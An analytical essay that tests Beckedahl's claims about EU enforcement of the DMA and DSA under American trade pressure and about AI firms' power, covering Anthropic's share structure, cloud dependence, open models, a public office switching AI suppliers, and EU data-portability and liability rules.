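The Commission enforces the DMA and, for the largest platforms, the DSA's strictest duties. It also negotiates tariffs for the EU. Beckedahl wrote in 2025 that these roles would sooner or later conflict and that the Commission would soften its enforcement to gain an advantage in trade talks. In the 2026 version, he asks whether Europe is trading democratic principles for lower tariffs on cars. If he is right, we should find cases that the Commission delayed, resolved leniently or dropped when the US government complained.

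The Commission imposed the first DMA fines on 23 April 2025, three weeks after Donald Trump announced tariffs on most of the world. It fined Apple 500 million euros for stopping app developers from pointing customers to cheaper offers outside the App Store, and Meta 200 million euros in the consent case. Both companies were given 60 days to comply, and both went to court. Beckedahl gives the Commission no credit for the fines. He writes that it had announced the cases a year earlier and had to act, so the decision was automatic and took no courage.

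The timing of the Commission's decisions counts against Beckedahl's remark about automatism. The DMA sets a target of twelve months for a decision, but the Google investigations, opened on the same day in March 2024 as those into Apple and Meta, took 28 months. If the target had forced the Commission to act against Apple and Meta, it would have done the same with Google. The delay fits Beckedahl's warning about trade pressure better, although a dispute over the layout of search results is also more complicated than one about links in an app.

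On 23 July 2026, the European Commission found in *Case DMA.100193* (2026) that Google Search ranked Google's own services for shopping, flights, trains and hotels above those of competitors. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google fined €890M in its first Digital Markets Act penalty*, reported that the fines totalled 890 million euros and also covered restrictions on developers in the Play Store. An AFP report in Digital Journal, *EU fines Google €890 million, risking U.S. fury* (2026), described the fines as a risk to relations with the United States. American pressure did not stop the Commission from imposing them.

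The pressure may have kept the fines down. *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the search fine of 460 million euros was 0.13 percent of Alphabet's turnover. The law allowed a fine about 75 times as large. Based on Rijo's percentage, the two fines together were less than one day's turnover. A low fine doesn't prove that anyone gave in, since regulators often set low fines under a new law so that their first decisions survive appeal. The orders to change nine search services could also cost Google more than the fine if the Commission enforces them.

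A case under the older competition law is better evidence of direct interference. In September 2025 the Commission postponed a fine against Google over its advertising technology after, according to press reports, its trade commissioner objected. Trade officials had held up a competition decision, which is the conflict Beckedahl describes. But the delay lasted only a few days, and the fine was 2.95 billion euros, more than four times Apple's and Meta's fines combined.

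The Commission usually replies that its digital laws are not up for negotiation. In June 2025, taz warned in a commentary that American companies might get a say in how the EU applied its rules on market power. The joint statement that the Commission signed with Washington in August promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers" without naming the DSA or the DMA. Beckedahl took the tariff deal as proof of how easily the Commission gives way, but the Commission made no definite concession on either law in the statement. In November, the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, openly tied lower steel tariffs to changes in the digital rules.

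Eleven days later the Commission fined X 120 million euros, the first fine under the DSA. X had sold blue check marks that looked like proof of identity, kept an inadequate database of its advertisements and obstructed researchers who wanted public data. X challenged the decision in court. The American government responded by barring Thierry Breton, the former commissioner behind the DSA, and four campaigners from the country. Two of the campaigners lead HateAid, a German organisation that helps victims of online abuse.

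Beckedahl's 2026 essay appeared two months after the fine and still complains that the Commission uses the DSA conspicuously often against porn sites and TikTok. That was a fair description in mid-2025, but not after the X decision, which punished a breach of researchers' access, an issue important to Beckedahl. In 2026 the Commission turned repeatedly to Meta, while TikTok received another preliminary finding in November, according to the European Commission (2026). "Timid" still describes the results better than the choice of targets. Meta avoided a fine in another case by promising a simpler way to report illegal posts. "People no longer need to click up to 20 times", the EU's technology commissioner said, as quoted in CNA's *Meta avoids EU fine after pledge to make reporting illicit posts easier* (2026). This may help users more than a fine that Meta would have appealed.

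So far the record supports a weaker version of Beckedahl's claim. Pressure from Washington may have slowed cases and kept fines low, but none of these cases was dropped. His other worry, that appeals can take years, would apply even without American pressure.

Others share Beckedahl's institutional argument. Zenner and Koomen (2026), in *Europe's Digital Rules Need an Independent Enforcer*, describe the same conflict between enforcing the rules and courting the governments whose companies must follow them. Zenner works for a conservative member of the European Parliament, so the concern extends beyond digital rights campaigners. Zenner and Koomen count 171 digital laws and 315 bodies that enforce them. They also report that Ireland's data protection authority dismisses 99.93 percent of complaints without a substantive decision, which supports Beckedahl's complaint that data protection law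 would be stronger if Ireland enforced it. Heidebrecht and Tokarski also want an independent European digital authority. Piétron and Staab wanted one in 2021, but because they worried about state surveillance if the Commission could access the platforms' databases.

A separate authority could not bargain away a fine in tariff talks, because it would not take part in them. The US government could still threaten the governments that appoint the authority's heads and approve its budget. EU case law also limits how much discretion the Commission can delegate to an agency, so a strong authority might require a treaty change, which every member state would have to approve.

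### Too much regulation or too little

The companies complain mostly about the burden. Apple has held back some features in Europe and blames the DMA's interoperability rules. Euronews' *The EU's DMA* (2026) is subtitled "Fines, delayed features and unclear benefits". The delays hurt customers, although Apple decides what to withhold and has an interest in making the law unpopular. Mike Masnick, writing on the American blog Techdirt in June 2026, blames Europe for its own dependence on American technology and quotes *The Economist* on decades of over-regulation. Over-regulation may explain why Europe has no Google, but it is a weak argument against the DMA, whose duties fall on a handful of very large companies. The argument is stronger against the DSA, which also covers medium-sized European services, though it exempts small ones from most of its duties.

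The American government adds that the rules discriminate against American companies. Six of the seven gatekeepers are American, including Booking, whose parent company is based in Connecticut. But the Weizenbaum-Institut calculates that American companies hold more than 90 percent of the market value of the world's fifty largest listed platform companies, so almost any threshold based on size would apply mostly to American companies. A fairer test would be whether the Commission treats ByteDance, the only non-American gatekeeper, more leniently for the same conduct.

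While the DSA was still a bill, the Frankfurt law professor Alexander Peukert (2022) warned of its risks and side effects in *Zu Risiken und Nebenwirkungen des Gesetzes über digitale Dienste (Digital Services Act)*. The free-speech objection is strongest against the risk assessments. "Negative effects on civic discourse" can come from legal posts, and a company that fears a fine for doing too little has a reason to hide too much. The Commission, which would judge whether a company has done enough, is also a political body. Anyone who distrusts it on tariffs should also distrust it on election posts, so critics of the DSA and Beckedahl have the same reason to want an independent authority. In the DSA's favour, it leaves the definition of illegal content to other laws and gives people whose posts disappear a way to object, and the fine against X did not punish anyone's opinions.

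Others think the laws do too little. The media scholar Martin Andree, co-author of *Digitaler Neustart*, calls for breaking the tech companies' monopolies, according to the Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Martin Andree warnt vor Macht und Risiken der Tech-Konzerne*. In a statement to the Bundestag, Kuenstner called the lack of effective powers to break companies up the biggest gap in the DMA. Beckedahl also wants a break-up. Under the DMA, three decisions against a company within eight years let the Commission open an investigation that can end in a forced sale. Google may already have two, since the decisions on Search and the Play Store appear to count separately.

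A forced sale would limit how many markets one owner controls, which matters a good deal to someone worried about tech oligarchs, but it would not loosen the hold of a single network. If Google sold YouTube, the new owner would still dominate free video, and if Meta sold Instagram, people would stay because their friends are there. To loosen that hold, the EU would have to extend the duty to connect, which now covers only messengers, to social networks.

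## AI companies and the large platforms, 2022 to 2026

The EU signed the DSA and the DMA into law in autumn 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Beckedahl now applies his question of power to the companies that build such systems, briefly in his September 2026 essay on press freedom and at more length in an article on Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models. He published it on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading.

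### AI summaries in search

In the September essay, Beckedahl cites a 2021 study by Germany's media regulators, which found that ten to fifteen media brands supplied well over 80 percent of the headlines Google displayed. He adds that Google has about 90 percent of the search market and that its News and Discover services come preinstalled on every Android device. He thinks Google's AI summaries, which answer queries above the list of links, narrow what people see even further.

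This is plausible, because a summary gives many readers no reason to click on the few sources it draws on. Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. In searches with a summary, they clicked on an ordinary result 8 percent of the time and on a source inside the summary 1 percent of the time. In searches without one, they clicked on an ordinary result 15 percent of the time. Some of the gap may come from the kind of question, since Google tends to summarise when a short answer is enough.

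Lost clicks hurt publishers, but Beckedahl's claim is about the variety of outlets. Testing it would require running the same searches and comparing the outlets cited in the summaries with those in the links below. The summaries might cite more small specialist sites than the links do. The 2021 figure also predates the summaries, so ordinary ranking had already produced the narrow selection he objects to.

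His argument about bargaining power is stronger. In December 2025 the European Commission opened a competition case over whether publishers can keep their articles out of Google's AI answers without losing their place in its search results. If they can't, newspapers that want to stay in the search results have to supply material for a product that keeps readers away from their own sites.

### Who controls Anthropic

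In the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *Anthropic-Börsengang stellt erneut die digitale Machtfrage* (2026) ("Anthropic's stock market listing again poses the digital question of power"), Beckedahl complains that journalists cover technology like sport. Anthropic's share sale raised 81.3 billion dollars, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Beckedahl was more interested in the seven founders, who he said would have "total control" of one of the most powerful companies in the world.

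In *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) explains that, under Anthropic's filing, a company owned by the founders holds a single special share with 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide. Issuing more stock does not dilute that vote. Public shareholders divide the other 49.9 percent, and Amazon and Google hold mainly non-voting shares. Each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares. Together, the founders own roughly a tenth of the company but have a majority of the votes.

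The Long-Term Benefit Trust limits the founders' power by electing a majority of the board. At the time of the filing, it had four trustees, including former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and one empty seat. The founders choose only the remaining directors. If most of the founders cannot agree on a vote, their special share is voted in proportion to the public shareholders' votes. The share lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The board's trust-elected majority could dismiss the chief executive against the founders' wishes, which is hard to reconcile with "total control".

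It is uncertain how independent the trust would be in such a conflict. Popular AI (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the filing gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy, so they depend on the directors they pick. Shortly before the listing, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the trust's governing agreement is not public. The agreement presumably includes a way for a large majority of shareholders to dissolve the trust. The trustees choose their own successors.

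The trust therefore weakens Beckedahl's wording more than his argument. He objects that a few people whom nobody else can remove make decisions that concern everyone. Even with four trustees added to the seven founders, someone in Dresden still cannot remove any of them. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the public interest against shareholders' returns. But under Delaware law, only shareholders who own enough stock can sue to enforce that duty.

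### The founders' motives

Beckedahl writes that the founders think AI is extremely dangerous, believe only they can handle it responsibly, and therefore have to win the race to "superintelligence". The first claim is accurate, since the filing includes a warning to investors about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

The second part goes beyond what the company has said. Anthropic has long described its work as a bet that powerful AI is coming anyway, and that it is better to have developers who care about safety among the leaders than to leave the lead to others. This argument requires Anthropic to be more careful than some of its rivals, but not the only responsible company. It also gives Anthropic a reason to keep up with the fastest companies, which may look to an outsider much like racing to win.

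Beckedahl says nobody should have to trust these people to make the right decisions of their own accord. This holds whatever their motives, and even if they were the most careful people in the industry, since they can change their minds or leave.

### Partners and the American government

Beckedahl also argues that Anthropic's talk of responsibility should not fool anyone, because the company is Big Tech. He says computing contracts and mutual investments tie it closely to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's SpaceX.

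Anthropic's ties to Amazon and Google are well established. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, describes how both invested in Anthropic while supplying it with cloud computing. Microsoft followed in November 2025, promising to invest up to five billion dollars while Anthropic agreed to buy 30 billion dollars' worth of its cloud services. Beckedahl gives no details on SpaceX. "Mutual" investment is loose wording, because the partners own shares in Anthropic while Anthropic mostly pays them for computing, but money does go in both directions and each partner gains when Anthropic grows. The partners' shares do not let them outvote the founders, and their influence comes from supplying computers that Anthropic could not replace quickly.

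He offers no evidence for his claim that Anthropic cooperates "most closely" with American authorities. Some existed by 2024, when Anthropic partnered with Palantir to offer Claude to defence and intelligence agencies. But in early 2026 the company and the Pentagon disagreed about what the military could use Claude for. DW, Germany's international broadcaster, reported that the Pentagon then classed Anthropic as a risk to its supply chain, a label it normally reserves for foreign companies. The two sides still talk, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attended a meeting on AI at the White House in September.

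The dispute undermines the word "closely" but supports Beckedahl's older argument about dependence on American suppliers. His thought experiment about the sanctioned newsroom imagined a supplier that obeys its government. In the dispute, a supplier refused and the government tried to punish it. A European customer might reasonably worry about both cases.

### What the new wealth could buy

The listing made many people rich. Beckedahl expects these "new tech oligarchs" to put much of their money into philanthropy that steers the debate about AI. He says this giving is "guaranteed" to have less to do with the public interest than with the donors' ideology and business.

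Anthropic's shares closed at just over 97 dollars on the first day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). At that price, each founder's holding is worth about 23 billion dollars. All seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent, which comes to about 130 billion dollars in total if the price holds. One percent of that would pay for more AI policy research than any German campaign group could fund. The founders would also keep their control after giving the money away, because the special share doesn't depend on how many ordinary shares they keep. Lichtenberg puts the limit at 98 percent, so a founder who had given away nearly everything would still have a say in how the company votes.

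"Guaranteed" is too strong for money that the founders have mostly not yet given. They could spend it on malaria nets. AI companies do already pay for political campaigns, however. In February 2026 Anthropic gave 20 million dollars to Public First Action, an American group that supports candidates in favour of AI rules. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had helped to fund a rival group, Leading the Future, which opposes strict rules. So the money doesn't all push in one direction, and some of it pays for regulation, which Beckedahl wants too. His better point is about what goes unfunded. Rich donors who worry about superintelligence may not care much about liability or about how a small firm changes its AI supplier, and then these questions get less attention. (His own article ends with an appeal for donations.)

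### How the large platforms keep their lead

Beckedahl fears that a large part of knowledge work will pass through a single company that takes a cut. He hopes this business model fails, because he thinks it works only if customers depend on the company and cannot leave.

Anthropic is a long way from that position. In June 2026 it reported annualised revenue of 47 billion dollars, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Races Toward a Wall Street Debut With a Confidential SEC Filing*. That revenue, from customers around the world, equals about one percent of Germany's yearly economic output, and the company was still losing money. It can also earn money without trapping customers, as long as its models are better than the others. But investors valued it on the first day at roughly 1.6 trillion dollars, about 35 times that revenue, so they must expect enormous growth, customers who stay,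 or both.

Whether AI will end up with one supplier or a few depends on what a newcomer needs to enter the market. *Big Tech kontra Gemeinwohl* (Butollo and Görnemann, 2025), a paper for the Weizenbaum-Institut in Berlin, lists the platform companies' advantages: their users' data, the knowledge they have gathered elsewhere (often in disregard of copyright), computing power, and products through which they can distribute AI.

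The data advantage seems the weakest of these. Butollo and Görnemann themselves write that data from platform users are neither plentiful nor specific enough for a general language model. Anthropic had no search engine or social network but still built leading models.

Computing power is a much higher barrier. Training a leading model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, most of them designed by Nvidia, in data centres that few companies can afford. Amazon, Microsoft and Google own such data centres and rent them out. The AI Now Institute argues that these companies earn money whichever model wins, because every chatbot answer uses computing that someone has to pay for. By its account, Microsoft was entitled to 20 percent of OpenAI's revenue, and OpenAI was also spending more than a billion dollars a year on Microsoft's services. Even CoreWeave, a rival cloud provider, depended on Microsoft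 as a customer.

The institute's paper described AI as an unproven technology with little demand, which was still defensible at the time. Anthropic's revenue has since disproved this, but the argument about the cloud has become stronger, because more demand means more rent for the owners of the data centres.

Microsoft can distribute its assistant through Office, and Google can distribute Gemini through search and email, so people come across these products without looking for them. Butollo and Görnemann cite a 2025 KPMG survey in which German companies worried about depending on single technology firms but still turned mainly to Microsoft, Google and Amazon for AI. Platform owners can also keep rivals off their services. In October 2025 Meta announced that it would bar rival general-purpose chatbots from WhatsApp's interface for businesses, and the European Commission opened a competition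 case in December.

### Newcomers, falling prices and open models

The best evidence against permanent concentration is Anthropic. Former OpenAI leaders founded it in 2021, and by June 2026 it was ahead of OpenAI and of SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI company xAI, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). In five years a newcomer overtook the company it had split from, which does not happen in social networks. Axios warned that the lead could be brief because Google was planning to raise 80 billion dollars to expand. This is mixed news for Beckedahl, because the market for models is open enough for a new company to reach the top, but this one got there with Amazon's and Google's money and computers.

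Models are also getting cheaper. The AI Now Institute describes a growing consensus that they are becoming a commodity, because efficiency gains cut costs and more large models appear to compete with the existing ones. This helps anyone who needs only the performance of earlier top models, including small competitors. It does not necessarily hurt the cloud companies, because cheaper models are good for companies that already have the customers. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap, capable model in January 2025, Nvidia lost almost 17 percent of its value in a day, but the shares of Amazon, Meta and Apple rose.

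Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, put more direct pressure on a supplier like Anthropic. The AI Now Institute called one of them, the DeepSeek model, comparable to OpenAI's latest release at the time. A company that raises its prices sharply therefore risks losing customers to a model that is almost as good.

The origin of these models is awkward for Beckedahl, because his alternatives to Big Tech depend largely on Chinese companies and on Big Tech itself. Many of the strongest models come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, and the best-known American ones, the Llama models, came from Meta. These companies could stop publishing new models, but they could not remotely delete the ones people have already downloaded to their own servers, whereas Amazon could delete *1984* from its customers' Kindles.

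### An office changes its supplier

Beckedahl wants switching AI providers to be as easy as switching mobile operators, and says people who have built their work around one model must be able to take their data and workflows with them. He also wants public authorities to prefer open models that they can run and check on their own servers, and writes that tax money should not create new dependence.

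Suppose a city's housing benefit office uses Claude to summarise applications and draft replies, and the price doubles, so the office considers switching to another supplier's model. It already keeps the applications in its own filing system. The instructions staff have written for the model are plain text and easy to copy, but another model may follow them differently and overlook, for instance, a second tenant's income. The connections between the model and the filing system will move easily only if they use an open standard, such as the widely used Model Context Protocol, which came from Anthropic. If the office has paid for a version of the model trained on its past decisions, it will probably lose that version, which cannot run without the original supplier's model.

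The remaining steps take longer. The office should run both models on several hundred closed cases and compare their mistakes. It also has to repeat its data protection checks, retrain staff and probably put the new contract out to tender. The comparison with changing mobile operators makes the job sound easier than it is, because people who change operators keep their number and make calls as before. A right to export data would solve only the simplest part. It would help more if the office kept its instructions and a set of test cases outside the supplier's system from the first day.

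With an open model on its own servers, the office would have avoided the price rise, but it would have had to buy chips, most likely from Nvidia, and find people to maintain them. That makes little sense for a small town with a few dozen applications a week, so towns would have to share a public data centre. A model somewhat behind the best is adequate for drafting letters.

The model might well be Chinese. If it runs on a German server without outside connections, the applicants' data stay there, but it can still give slanted answers about Taiwan. Such a slant would matter a great deal in a school, though it hardly matters for housing benefit. Beckedahl's idea that authorities could check open models is only partly right. They can test how the model behaves as often as they like, but they cannot tell from the weights which texts the developer trained it on.

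Beckedahl's colleagues Jasmin Ehbauer and Michael Kolain report in the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *KI als Gesellschaftspolitik* (2026) ("AI as social policy") that Chancellor Friedrich Merz wants German companies to rely on foreign models until Germany's own are ready. They object that governments have followed this strategy for decades while dependence on American firms grew. Butollo and Görnemann propose that the state pay for open and publicly run models, and recommend open interfaces for public offices. Beckedahl's proposal on purchasing could be carried out sooner, because an authority can already download a foreign model and stop depending on its maker for that version.

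### How far EU law reaches

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives customers the right to leave a cloud provider with no more than two months' notice. The provider then normally has 30 days to help them move, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. From 12 January 2027, providers may not charge for the switch. The law covers software rented over the internet, so it probably covers most AI services of the kind the housing office uses.

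Customers can take their inputs and outputs with them, but not the provider's trade secrets or intellectual property. The office could therefore demand its prompts and the model's replies, but it would have a weak claim to the specially trained version, and no law can make another model behave the same way.

The DMA lists cloud computing among the services that can make a company a gatekeeper, but its usual test counts monthly users, which suits a social network better than a cloud provider whose customers are companies. In November 2025 the Commission opened investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as gatekeepers anyway. The DMA has no category for AI models. It covers AI inside a listed service, such as Google Search, and a chatbot that operates other services for its user might qualify as a "virtual assistant". A model that companies build into their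 own software is mostly not covered, so being Big Tech in Beckedahl's sense does not make Anthropic a gatekeeper.

The DSA has a similar gap, because it deals with services that carry or store other people's content, whereas a chatbot writes its own. It applies more clearly once a chatbot searches the web. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search function in 2025, far above the 45 million at which the strictest duties begin. Google's summaries are part of a search engine that already has those duties, so the yearly risk assessment should cover their effect on media variety. This requirement is the most useful rule available for addressing the worry in Beckedahl's September essay.

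Beckedahl asks who pays for damage that AI causes. The European Commission dropped its planned AI liability directive in 2025, but a revised product liability directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must apply its rules to products sold after 9 December 2026. People can claim for injury, damaged property or lost private data without proving that the maker was careless. They cannot use the directive to claim for purely financial losses or discrimination, which are the more likely kinds of harm in an office.

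If the housing office wrongly refuses someone's benefit because of a bad summary, that person can still appeal. The office's contract with the supplier determines whether it can recover its costs. An office that has downloaded a free model usually has no such contract, so it doesn't depend on a supplier but pays for the mistakes itself.
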